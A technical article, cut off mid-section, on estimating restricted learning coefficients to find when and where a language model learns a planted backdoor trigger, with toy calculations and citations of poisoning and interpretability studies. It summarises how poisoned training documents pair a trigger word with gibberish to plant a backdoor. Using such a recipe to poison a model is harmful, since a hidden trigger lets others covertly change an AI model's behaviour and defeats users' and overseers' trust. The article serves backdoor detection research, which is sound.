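# Restricted learning coefficients for finding when and where a network learns a planted trigger

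## Planted triggers and the learning coefficient

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific pattern, called the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a simple backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, followed by the word SUDO in angle brackets and several hundred randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words). Scattering 250 such documents through the training data was enough to create the backdoor. The trained models continue ordinary text normally but produce gibberish when the trigger is appended to it.

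An untrained network makes no such distinction, so the weights must have changed at some point in training to produce the switch. The local learning coefficient (LLC), a quantity from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures how a network's loss responds to small changes in its weights. Researchers can restrict it to one component, such as an attention head (a unit that carries information from earlier words to later ones), and to one kind of data, such as text containing the trigger. These restricted estimates might show when a planted trigger forms and which components carry it. No published study appears to have made exactly that measurement, so the evidence on triggers is indirect.

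A planted trigger makes a good test case because the experimenter knows which documents taught the behaviour, at which training steps they went in, and what the network should do if it has learned from them. For most abilities of a language model, nobody picks out the training data responsible or plans when the ability will form. With a planted trigger, the experimenter can also train a clean twin, a second network on the same data with harmless documents in place of the poisoned ones, and compare the two.

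The behaviour has to be measurable at every checkpoint, meaning each copy of the weights saved during training. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the SUDO experiments, gives this as a reason for choosing gibberish. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write vulnerable code, can only be measured reliably after further training on the task. Gibberish can be measured without that training, as a jump in perplexity, which is a measure of how improbable the generated tokens are. The researchers compared perplexity with and without the trigger on 300 text excerpts and took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of clear degradation.

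The experimenter cannot tell from any of this which weights produce the behaviour. Training adjusts all the weights at once, and the poisoned documents don't specify which ones should store it.

### Whether, when and where

Planting a trigger in the training data does not guarantee that a network learns it, so researchers have to test for it in the network's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports early tests on the Apertus language models, whose training data included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, meant to trigger replies in German. The released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, and the researchers suspect that there were too few examples. A study that skipped this test would have tried to locate a backdoor that the models may not have learned.

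The date of learning needs a definition because Souly and colleagues spread their poisoned documents at random throughout training, so exposure builds up gradually and no single step installs the backdoor. An experimenter can date behavioural onset, the first checkpoint at which a stated measure, such as the rise in perplexity, passes a threshold fixed in advance. Trigger acquisition, the stretch of training in which the network comes to respond to the trigger, may well start earlier, since weights can move some way before the output crosses the threshold. An LLC curve that turned at the same checkpoint as the perplexity curve would only confirm the date of onset. It would be more interesting if the LLC curve turned earlier in the poisoned run and showed no such turn in the clean twin.

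Work on a harmless backdoor shows that location is the hardest of the three questions. Gaperon is a family of French-English language models trained to continue English text in French after a three-word Latin phrase. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the switch in the 8-billion-parameter version by activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and again with noise in its place, then copied one component's activity from the triggered run into the noised run and measured how much of the preference for French came back. In the early layers, where the model assembles the trigger from its pieces, no single attention head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restored only 20 to 25%. One feed-forward block in the last layer accounted for about 63%.

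Some of the heads that matter for the trigger also matter for ordinary French or German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between the two groups as shared heads divided by all heads in either group, and found values from 0.18 to 0.43. A head-by-head measurement may therefore have to detect a small effect spread over many heads that also do something else.

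A component that "carries" a trigger might respond to the trigger, cause the triggered behaviour, or both. Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate directions, and found directions that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, removing those found in attention and feed-forward blocks rarely stopped the switch to French. LLC estimation is closer to testing causation because it perturbs weights and records the effect on the loss, but a loss that is sensitive to a component's weights does not by itself establish what the component does.

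### Degenerate minima and volume scaling

The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts text. It is the average, over many pieces of text, of the negative log probability the model gave to the actual next token. L(w) is the loss of a network with weights w, averaged over the whole data distribution, and Lₙ(w) is the same average over a sample of n examples. The weights at a checkpoint are w*, which is a local minimum if no nearby weights have a lower loss.

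The minima of a neural network's loss are usually degenerate, which means the loss has zero curvature in at least one direction. In such a direction the loss is either perfectly flat or rises more slowly than the square of the distance, whereas in the textbook picture of a bowl it rises with the square in every direction. For example, suppose a network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by a·b, and the right answer is to multiply by 1. Doubling a and halving b doesn't change the output, so the minima form a curve along which the loss is flat. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, note that in practice zero-curvature directions are often the majority.

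The LLC puts a number on this by counting nearly-as-good weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take a small ball around w* and ask what volume V(ε) of it has a loss within ε of L(w*). As the tolerance ε shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it shrinks as a power:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. In general, the formula also includes a power of −log ε, which does not change λ. A model with one weight is enough to show how the exponent works.

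- **Loss w².** The loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The "volume" is the length of that interval, 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.
- **Loss w⁴.** The interval now runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). Its length is 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

When the tolerance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, while the second shrinks only from about 0.63 to 0.2. A lower LLC means the minimum is more degenerate, so more of the nearby range stays within the tolerance as it falls.

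The same reasoning gives an LLC of 1/(2k) for a loss of w^(2k). The introductory essay *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses this rule to explain why curvature alone is a poor guide to effective dimension. (RLCT, short for real log canonical threshold, is the name for the learning coefficient in algebraic geometry.) The second derivative of w⁴ at zero is zero, so counting curved directions would give this model no effective dimensions, even though its loss depends on w. Doubling the LLC gives a more sensible count of one dimension for w² and half a dimension for w⁴. With d weights and a loss that curves upward in every direction at its minimum, the LLC is d/2, and degeneracy can only lower it.

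The steepness of the valley does not affect the exponent. A loss of 100w² has a much narrower valley than w², but the interval where it is below ε has length 0.2ε^(1/2), so the exponent is still 1/2.

An equivalent definition, which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, use, halves the tolerance and looks at what becomes of the volume:

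λ = −lim log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ], as ε goes to 0

Under this interpretation, the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum.

The LLC describes how precisely a given network has to set its weights, not how elaborate the resulting function is, so a higher LLC does not imply more complicated behaviour. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model that blends two functions in the proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. If the function at w = 1 is the identity and the function at w = 0 is a random lookup table, the identity has an LLC of 1/2 and the lookup table 1/16. A rise in the LLC while a network learns the trigger would likewise indicate that its weights have to be set more precisely.

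### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from an average instead:

λ̂ = nβ · [ average of Lₙ(w) over sampled weights − Lₙ(w*) ]

In words: perturb the weights around the checkpoint, see how much the loss goes up on average, and multiply by a constant. The perturbations come from a localized posterior, a probability distribution over weights that gives more probability to low loss and to closeness to the checkpoint:

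p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

The loss weight nβ sets how strongly the loss affects a setting's probability. With nβ = 30, if two settings are equally far from the checkpoint w*, the one whose loss is 0.1 higher is about twenty times less probable. A larger localization strength γ makes weights far from w* less probable, whatever their loss.

An example with one weight shows why the average loss recovers the volume exponent. Without the spring, a loss of w² makes the posterior a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is therefore also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives the exponent, 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), and the same multiplication gives 1/4.

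The general argument uses the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight near the checkpoint. For large n, the free energy grows as n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n, so computing it would reveal λ. Computing it directly is infeasible, but Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, showed in 2013 that the average of n·Lₙ(w) matches the free energy in its leading terms if β = 1/log n. Subtracting n·Lₙ(w*) from this average and dividing by log n gives the estimator. However, the theory covers a ball with a sharp boundary, while the estimator uses a spring-like penalty. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the two give the same coefficient for suitable γ.

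Unsuitable values are easy to find. With the spring included again, the estimate for w² is nβ/(2nβ + γ). At nβ = 100 and γ = 1, this gives 0.498, close to the true value of 1/2. Raising γ to 200 with the same nβ gives 0.25, which is the true value for w⁴, so an ordinary bowl could be mistaken for a degenerate one.

The choice of nβ also involves a trade-off. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger value keeps the samples nearer the checkpoint and reduces bias, but the samples move less and the estimate gets noisier. Too small a value lets the samples escape into a different valley. The theoretical setting β = 1/log n would put nβ at about 8,700 for 100,000 examples, whereas Wang and colleagues used 23 and 30 for a small language model. Estimates at such different settings are not obviously comparable.

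### One step of the sampler

Drawing weights from the localized posterior is the expensive part. The usual tool is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary gradient descent on small batches of data with two additions, a pull back towards the checkpoint and a dose of random noise. Sampling starts at w = w*. Each step then changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2) · [ −nβ · ∇Lₘ(w) + γ · (w* − w) ] + noise

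Here ∇Lₘ(w) is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m examples, η is the step size, and the noise is an independent Gaussian draw for each weight, with variance η.

In this example, the loss is again w², the checkpoint is at 0, nβ = 100, γ = 1 and η = 0.001, and the sampler has reached w = 0.1. The gradient is 0.2, so the loss term in the brackets is −20. The spring adds −0.1. Half the step size times the total is about −0.01, which moves the weight to 0.09. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.032, three times the size of that move. If the noise is +0.02, the weight ends up at 0.11, further from the checkpoint than it began. Over many steps, the moves towards lower loss and the noise balance, and the weights visited approximate draws from the posterior.

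To turn the run into an estimate, the program records the batch loss at each step, discards the early steps, where the average is still rising, averages the rest, subtracts the loss at the checkpoint and multiplies by nβ. Each step takes roughly as much compute as a step of ordinary training, so the method scales to large networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a variant with the same estimator and posterior but a preconditioned SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight.

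*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD has been successful empirically, but that no theorem guarantees the sampler converges, and that it can be hard to tell whether it has converged without a known coefficient to compare against.

### The local-minimum assumption

Both the definition and the estimator assume that the checkpoint is a local minimum of the loss. If it is not, the sampler can find weights with a lower loss than w*, which makes the difference in the brackets and the estimate negative. For example, if the loss is w² and the checkpoint is at w* = 1 instead of 0, with nβ = 100 and γ = 1 as before, the samples settle near zero, where the loss is about 0.005 instead of 1. The estimate is then about −99.5, even though the learning coefficient cannot be negative. A stiffer spring makes the estimate less negative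 but causes the distortion already described.

Checkpoints taken in the middle of training are unlikely to be minima, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the estimates on the weaker grounds that, although the values may be off, there is reason to believe they put components in the right order, and that in practice the curves have tracked real changes inside networks. For a planted trigger, the assumption that a checkpoint is a minimum is least plausible while the network is learning the trigger, which is when the measurement matters. The network is still getting better at predicting what follows the trigger, so there are nearby weights that predict it better than the checkpoint's weights do.

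## Restricting the coefficient to chosen weights and chosen data

The ordinary LLC is a single number for the whole network on its whole training distribution. A planted trigger comes from just a few hundred documents and may involve only some of the weights. Wang and colleagues defined a version of the coefficient in which the experimenter chooses which weights may vary and which data are used to compute the loss.

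They divide the weights into a component V, such as one attention head, and everything else, U, so that the checkpoint has two parts, w* = (u*, v*). U stays frozen at u*. A distribution q′ of the experimenter's choice replaces the training distribution q, and L′ is the average loss on q′. Around v* they take a ball small enough that no v inside it has a lower loss on q′ than v* has. If vol(ε) is the volume of the part of the ball where L′(u*, v) is within ε of L′(u*, v*), the restricted coefficient is

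λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ], as ε goes to 0

This is the ordinary definition applied to fewer weights and a different loss. Restricting only the weights gives the weight-restricted LLC, and restricting only the data gives the data-restricted LLC. The paper uses "refined" instead of "restricted". When all the weights are free and q′ = q, the result is the ordinary LLC.

Lau and colleagues point out that the coefficient at a degenerate minimum depends on the data distribution. If the loss always curved upward in every direction, the coefficient would be half the number of free weights on any data, and changing the data would be pointless.

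A network with two weights, p and r, shows how this could locate a trigger. Its output is p·x + r·t, where x is +1 or −1 at random and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The right output is x + t, and the checkpoint p = r = 1 produces it exactly. On clean data the average squared error is (p − 1)², and r has no effect. On triggered data it is (p − 1)² + (r − 1)². The coefficients are:

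| Weights free to vary | Clean data | Triggered data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| r only | 0 | 1/2 |
| both | 1/2 | 1 |

Only r, the weight that implements the trigger, has a coefficient that depends on whether the trigger is present.

### Sampling one component on one kind of data

The estimator changes in the same two ways as the definition. The localized posterior now covers V alone, and its loss term uses q′:

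1. Start at v = v*. The weights in U stay at u* throughout.
2. Draw a batch of m examples from q′ and compute the loss L′ₘ(u*, v) and its gradient.
3. Record the loss.
4. Take the usual SGLD step, but only in V: discard the part of the gradient that belongs to U, and add noise only to the weights in V.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the planned number of draws. Then run further chains, each from v* with fresh batches and noise.
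6. Turn the recorded losses into an estimate as for the ordinary LLC, using the checkpoint's loss on q′.

The paper describes step 4 as projecting the SGLD update onto V. The loss in step 3 requires no extra computation, because the program must already compute it to get the gradient.

Wang and colleagues ran this on a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, with these settings:

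- step size η = 0.001
- loss weight nβ = 30
- localization strength γ = 200
- four chains of 200 draws each
- no burn-in, so they discarded no early draws

In a direction where the loss is flat, the spring keeps a weight within about 0.07 of its checkpoint value (one standard deviation). Each step also removes a tenth of the distance to the checkpoint, since ηγ/2 = 0.1, so a chain spreads out in about ten steps. Skipping burn-in therefore makes little difference over 200 draws. However, a spring this stiff also distorts the estimates. For a loss of w², these settings give about 0.12 instead of 1/2.

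The procedure takes a lot of compute because every combination of component and dataset needs its own chains. Measuring all 16 heads on three datasets takes 38,400 sampling steps at one checkpoint, while training the model took about 50,000 steps in total.

Drawing the samples under the training distribution q and only evaluating them on q′ takes less compute. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Structural Inference* to compute a covariance between losses. They can then reuse one set of samples per component for any number of datasets, and each further dataset requires only some forward passes. This works for the covariance, but plugging such samples into the LLC formula would not give a data-restricted LLC.

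The difference is large for a rare trigger. Suppose a weight b affects the loss only on triggered text, where the loss is b², and one training example in a thousand contains the trigger. The training loss is then 0.001·b². Without a spring, sampling on triggered data correctly gives 1/2. Sampling on the training data lets b vary much more, because errors on triggered text hardly affect the average loss. The same formula, still applied to the loss on triggered data, then gives 500, which mostly reflects how rare the trigger is. With a spring at γ = 200 and nβ = 30, sampling on triggered data gives about 0.12 and sampling on the training data gives about 0.15, so a stiff spring can hide that the two procedures measure different things.

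### When components share the work

The weights p and r were easy to tell apart because each had its own term in the loss. In many network mechanisms, one component detects something and another acts on it, so their combined effect is more like a product. The simplest loss with this structure is (ab − c)², where a and b are weights in different components and c is the target strength of their combined effect.

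When c = 1, one minimum is a = b = 1. With both weights free, the minima form the curve ab = 1, and the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a thin band along it. The band's width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the full coefficient is 1/2. With b frozen at 1, the loss is (a − 1)², which also has a coefficient of 1/2. By symmetry, freezing a at 1 and varying b gives 1/2 too. These values are the same at any minimum with c ≠ 0. The two restricted coefficients add up to 1, which is twice the full coefficient.

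With c = 0 the loss is a²b². At the origin, the area of the region where it is below ε, inside the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, is

4 · ε^(1/2) · [ 1 + ½ · log(1/ε) ]

The logarithm doesn't affect the exponent, so the full coefficient is again 1/2. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives a general rule that leads to the same value. For a product of powers, the coefficient is the smallest of the reciprocals of the exponents. But if b is frozen at 0, the loss is zero for every a, so the volume does not shrink as ε falls and the coefficient of a alone is 0. The coefficient of b alone is also 0 when a is frozen at 0, for the same reason.

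There are other minima with c = 0, such as a = 2 and b = 0, where changing b has an effect but changing a does not.

| Minimum | Both free | a only | b only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c = 1, at a = b = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c = 0, at a = 2, b = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c = 0, at a = b = 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The pair has the same coefficient in every row, but the restricted values sum to 1, 1/2 and 0. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) gives the rule behind this. Coefficients add when their directions are independent. When the directions cross, as the two axes do at the origin of a²b², the combined coefficient is the smallest one.

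Let a be the strength with which an early head recognises the trigger, and b the strength with which a later component turns that signal into gibberish. Once the network has learned the trigger, the first row applies, and an experimenter who measures the components one at a time will count the trigger twice. The experimenter cannot tell from the two numbers whether the components belong to one mechanism or two.

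The last row can also describe a learned trigger with a backup. Suppose either of two heads can produce the behaviour by itself, and let a and b now measure how far each head falls short of producing it. The loss is zero whenever a or b is zero, as in a²b². When both heads work perfectly, disturbing either one alone does no harm, so each has a coefficient of 0 and a component-by-component search would miss the trigger. Such backups are a realistic worry, since Baker and colleagues cite several studies of self-repair, in which later layers of a language model compensate when researchers disable an earlier part.

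Shirodkar reports a case in trained networks that resembles the middle row. He trained small transformers on modular addition with seven optimizers. Under one of them, the scaling factor in front of the feed-forward block collapsed to about 3 billionths, which left the block with a constant input. The block's restricted coefficient had a median of 0.4 across random seeds, compared with 17 to 756 under the other optimizers. The low value correctly reflected that the block was doing nothing with the input, but the coefficient alone could not have revealed that the cause was a weight outside the block.

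A component can have a higher coefficient than the network that contains it. In an eight-layer transformer, Shirodkar estimated 147 ± 2 for one feed-forward block and 116.7 ± 2.2 for the whole model. Sampling error or unequal settings may explain this, but it is also possible in theory. The loss (z − x² − y² − s²)² is an example at the origin. When all four weights are free, z can compensate for any change in the other three, and the coefficient is 1/2. When z is frozen at 0, the loss becomes (x² + y² + s²)², which is below ε inside a sphere of radius ε^(1/4). The sphere's volume is proportional to ε^(3/4), so the coefficient rises to 3/4. A head's coefficient divided by the network's is therefore not the head's share of the trigger.

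The natural remedy is to let V contain several components at once, as Wang and colleagues did for one pair of heads. For the product loss with c = 1, the joint coefficient is 1/2 while the individual coefficients sum to 1, and this difference would reveal that the two weights share a function. For the two backups, the joint coefficient would reveal a mechanism that neither weight's own coefficient shows. But there are many combinations to measure, since sixteen heads make 120 pairs and a larger mechanism needs larger groups. Measuring pairs would probably have missed most of the early work in the Latin-phrase backdoor, because that work was spread over many heads.

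The estimate can fail when V is very small. When Shirodkar restricted the sampler to a single hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights had both collapsed, the estimate was negative and no sampler setting passed his convergence checks. A working unit might behave better than this extreme case, but the result is a reason to start with whole heads and blocks.

### Which triggered data

"Triggered data" can mean several things, and the coefficient depends on which one the experimenter picks. The simplest choice is whole documents that contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues average the loss over every next-token prediction in a text of 1,024 tokens. These language models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so the predictions before the trigger cannot depend on it. If 200 tokens follow the trigger, only about a fifth of the terms in the average can depend on it, and the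 rest measure how well the network predicts ordinary text.

Including the earlier tokens can only raise the coefficient, provided the checkpoint is a minimum for both parts of the text, because fewer weight settings keep the loss within a small tolerance on the whole document than on the later part alone. A head that is important for ordinary English would then look important on triggered documents too.

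The alternative is to average only over the tokens after the trigger, but this also changes the effect of nβ. When the average covers the whole document, an nβ of 30 gives those tokens an effective weight of only about 6, because they make up a fifth of the average. Dropping the earlier tokens while leaving nβ at 30 raises that weight fivefold. Baker and colleagues make the general point that averaging over positions rescales the effective temperature. Unless the experimenter adjusts nβ, a comparison between whole and partial documents therefore mixes the change in tokens with the change in weight.

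The first few tokens after the trigger test the switch itself. Later tokens are less informative, because once a few random tokens have appeared, a network may continue the gibberish without using the trigger. Similarly, after a few French words, any bilingual model would carry on in French. Using only the first few tokens gives each batch fewer predictions and makes the estimate noisier, though the experimenter can partly compensate with larger batches, since it is easy to paste a trigger into any amount of fresh text.

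Fresh text is better because the poisoned training documents contain particular strings of random tokens. If a network had memorised some of those strings, it would have weights that matter for them but not for the trigger in general.

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a correct prediction after the trigger. The target can be the intended continuation, such as gibberish, or the text that would have followed without the trigger. This choice determines whether the checkpoint is near a minimum, which the definition requires. Training lowers the loss on q, but v* need not be a minimum for q′.

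The product example shows how much the estimate depends on the target continuation. Suppose b is frozen at 1 and the network has learned the trigger, so that a = 1. With the intended continuation as the target, the loss is (a − 1)², and the settings of Wang and colleagues give an estimate of about 0.12. With the normal continuation, the combined effect should be zero, so the loss is a². Nearby weights that weaken the trigger then have a lower loss, and the estimate is about −12. At a = 0, before the network has learned the trigger, the estimate is about −12 with the intended continuation and 0.12 with the normal one. The intended continuation therefore suits late checkpoints and the normal one suits early checkpoints, but neither suits the checkpoints in between.

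A clearly negative value is a useful warning that the checkpoint is not a minimum, as *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. But the absence of a negative value does not show that the checkpoint is a minimum. For example, at a = b = 0 with c = 1, changing either weight while the other is frozen does not change the loss, so both restricted estimates are exactly 0, but raising a and b together lowers the loss.

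The target can also be another network's predictions. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used a loss that measured how far the model's predicted probabilities were from those of a smaller, one-layer transformer. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two predictions agree.

An experimenter could go further than they did and use the checkpoint's own predictions on triggered text as the target. The loss at the checkpoint would then be zero, the lowest possible value, so every checkpoint would be a minimum. The coefficient would instead measure how precisely the weights have to be set to preserve whatever the network currently does after the trigger, even if it ignores the trigger. In the product example, the coefficient would still rise with learning, since its value for each weight alone is 0 while a and b are both zero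 and 1/2 once both are nonzero.

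## What theory predicts while a trigger is being learned

Until a network has learned a trigger, its checkpoints are not minima of the loss on triggered text, so a restricted estimate can mean different things before and after learning. A toy model with a single weight shows how large the difference can be. The calculations are new, not taken from a published paper, and show what the formulas imply in a simple case. A language model may behave differently.

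The weight b affects the output only when the input contains the trigger. At b = 0 the network ignores the trigger, and at b = 1 it gives the full planted response. The loss on triggered data is

L(b) = h(b − 1)²/2, with curvature h = 100

The loss on clean data does not depend on b. The sampler settings are nβ = 30 and γ = 200, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The calculations assume exact draws from the localized posterior, which SGLD only approximates.

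### After learning

At b = 1 the checkpoint is a minimum. If the loss on the evaluation data has curvature κ in the direction of b, the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(nβκ + γ). Their average excess loss is κ/2 times that variance, and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

λ̂ = ½ · nβκ / (nβκ + γ)

On triggered data κ is 100, and the estimate is about 0.47, close to the true coefficient of 1/2. On training data in which one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, κ is only 0.01, and the estimate falls to about 0.00075. The true coefficient is still 1/2, but the loss now holds b with a strength of only 0.3, compared with 200 for the spring, so the estimate is almost the same as for a weight that does nothing.

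This 600-fold difference is the reason to restrict the data. When Shirodkar measured one feed-forward block of a small transformer, the error was about 2, far too large to detect a contribution of 0.00075. Raising nβ on the mixed data would help in principle, but even an estimate of 0.25 would require an nβ of 20,000. Ordinary weights with a curvature of 100 would then have a posterior variance about 600 times smaller, so SGLD would need correspondingly smaller steps.

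*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) proves a more general result of this kind. It puts the probability of every continuation after every context into a large matrix, then splits the matrix into patterns, called modes, each with a singular value that measures its size. The simplest mode is a context that always has the same continuation, which follows no other context. Its singular value is the square root of the context's probability, so a trigger of this kind with a probability of 0.0001 would have a singular value of 0.01.

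Dropping the small modes simplifies the data distribution. Chen and Murfet show that if this change hardly affects the average log probabilities and gradients in the region the sampler explores, it hardly affects the LLC estimate either. Their bound on the difference grows with nβ, so they describe nβ as a resolution setting, since rarer patterns can affect the estimate at higher values.

The theorem applies only where the loss has a curvature below γ/nβ. This limit is 30 at the settings Chen and Murfet report from recent experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, and they cite an estimated curvature of 150 for a trained image classifier. The limit is about 7 at the toy model's settings, so the theorem applies to b on the mixed data, where the curvature is 0.01, but not on triggered data, where it is 100.

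### Before learning

Suppose the checkpoint is at a value b* below 1, and let d = 1 − b* be its distance from the target. The loss pulls the samples towards 1 with strength nβh = 3,000, while the spring pulls them back towards b* with strength γ = 200. With A = nβh + γ = 3,200, the samples have variance 1/A, and their mean is γd/A away from the target. The estimate follows in three steps:

1. The average loss of the samples is (h/2) · [ (γd/A)² + 1/A ].
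2. The loss at the checkpoint is (h/2) · d².
3. Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by nβ gives λ̂ = (nβh/2) · [ 1/A − d²(1 − γ²/A²) ].

With the numbers filled in, this is

λ̂ ≈ 0.47 − 1,494 · d²

Before any learning, d is 1 and the estimate is about −1,494. The sampler in effect trains the network on the trigger, moving the samples about 94% of the way to the target and reducing the average loss from 50 at the checkpoint to about 0.2.

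In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) list this among the pitfalls they try to avoid when choosing sampler settings. They associate it with weak localization, a high nβ and a small step size. Strengthening the localization by raising γ is a poor remedy in the toy model. Limiting the samples to moving 1% of the way to the target requires a γ of 297,000. At that value, the estimate at b = 0 is still about −30, and the estimate after learning drops from 0.47 to 0.005.

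The estimate cannot fall below −nβ times the loss that learning could remove, because the samples' average loss cannot be below the lowest possible loss. The toy model starts with a loss of 50, which is very high for a per-token average. If learning a trigger removed 5 units of loss, the limit at nβ = 30 would be −150.

The estimate changes sign where its two terms cancel:

d² = (nβh + γ) / [ nβh · (nβh + 2γ) ]

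At the standard settings this gives d ≈ 0.018, so the estimate becomes positive only when b passes 0.982. By then the triggered loss has fallen from 50 to about 0.016. Under plain gradient descent on the training mixture, the distance to the target shrinks exponentially, and the estimate takes almost six times as long to become positive as b takes to reach one half. Using the sign change to date the trigger would therefore put it long after behavioural onset.

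The choice of nβ moves the crossing:

| nβ | Estimate at b = 0 | b at the sign change | Time of sign change ÷ time to reach b = ½ | Estimate at b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.44 | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −28 | 0.92 | 3.7 | 0.17 |
| 10 | −486 | 0.971 | 5.1 | 0.42 |
| 30 | −1,494 | 0.982 | 5.8 | 0.47 |
| 100 | −4,998 | 0.990 | 6.7 | 0.49 |

A lower nβ makes the sign change happen earlier but also shrinks the final value, making it harder to measure. The spring strength γ matters much less. For any γ, the distance at the sign change stays between 1/√(2nβh) and 1/√(nβh), or between 0.013 and 0.018 at nβ = 30.

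A real component contains many weights besides b, and this can remove the sign change. Suppose a component has 10,000 independent weights with the same curvature on triggered data, and all of them except b are already at their best values. Each contributes 0.47, so the estimate starts at about 3,193 and ends at about 4,688. The whole rise comes from the negative term disappearing as the loss falls. The curvature does not change, although the curve is positive throughout and looks like steady growth in complexity. Repeating the measurement at a different nβ would reveal this; at nβ = 100, the same component would start at about −96.

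### Interpreting estimates away from a minimum

A negative estimate cannot be a learning coefficient, because a volume cannot grow as the tolerance ε shrinks. The definition also requires a ball around the checkpoint in which no weights have lower loss than the checkpoint, but at b = 0 every ball around the checkpoint contains such weights.

Ignoring that requirement does not give an exponent of −1,494, or any exponent that depends on nβ, under either definition of the volume. If the volume includes every nearby weight whose loss is at most ε above the checkpoint's, it always includes the downhill half of the ball, so it does not shrink to zero and the exponent is 0. If it includes only weights whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's in either direction, it shrinks in proportion to ε on any slope, and the exponent is 1.

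Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calls the quantity measured at such checkpoints a finite-scale response, to distinguish it from an LLC estimate. For a loss that is a pure slope with gradient g and no curvature, Cai shows that the estimate is

−(nβ)² · ‖g‖² / γ

This depends only on the gradient and the sampler settings. Cai's general formula, which includes curvature, reproduces the toy model's −1,494. Cai also measured negative estimates early in the training of small image classifiers.

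Cai's alternative estimate is the variance of the loss over the samples, multiplied by (nβ)². It does not require the loss at the checkpoint, and at a minimum of the loss it approaches the same coefficient as nβ grows. However, a slope still affects the estimate, now by increasing it. In the toy model it is about 11.4 before learning and 0.44 after. It falls as the network learns the trigger, whereas the usual estimate rises, so the direction of either curve is not by itself evidence that the network has become more or less complex.

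Chen and Murfet suggest why estimates at ordinary checkpoints can still be informative. If the estimator is insensitive to the small modes, it effectively measures a simplified loss that contains only the larger ones. A checkpoint may well be near a minimum of that loss even if it is not near a minimum of the full loss. They present this only as a plausible explanation.

For a planted trigger, this defence applies to the training mixture but fails on triggered data. The trigger is a tiny pattern in the mixture, and the toy estimate at b = 0 is a harmless 0.0003. Restricting the data to triggered inputs makes the trigger a dominant pattern, so its effect on the estimate is no longer negligible. This makes the trigger measurable after the network learns it, but invalidates the estimate before then.

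Elliott and colleagues argue that LLC estimates remain meaningful on evaluation data that differ from the training data if the same policies are optimal for both. They trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The same policies are optimal for every mixture that contains both kinds of episode, so the mixture used for evaluation can differ from the one used for training. The argument no longer holds if the cheese is always in the corner, because an agent that always goes to the corner is then optimal too.

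The same reasoning applies to the toy trigger. Setting b = 1 minimises the loss on every mixture that contains some triggered inputs, so an experimenter can change the mixture freely after learning. Setting b = 0 minimises the loss only when there are no triggered inputs.

With the normal continuation as the target, the triggered loss is hb²/2. The estimate is 0.47 at b = 0 and becomes negative once b passes 0.018, when the planted response has barely begun to form. The sign changes for the two targets would therefore bracket most of trigger acquisition, from b = 0.018 to b = 0.982. But the two loss curves give almost the same information without sampling, because each sign change only marks where the excess loss passes about 0.016.

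Using the checkpoint's own predictions as the target removes the slope. In this toy model, it also makes the estimate useless for detecting learning, because the curvature is always 100 and the estimate stays at 0.47 throughout. This target can reveal learning only if the curvature changes, as it does when one weight controls how much another matters.

### Triggers with a detector and a response

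For a detector of strength a and a response of strength b, the triggered loss is again a product loss, h(ab − 1)²/2. Suppose both start at 0 and grow together, and the experimenter freezes b and varies only a.

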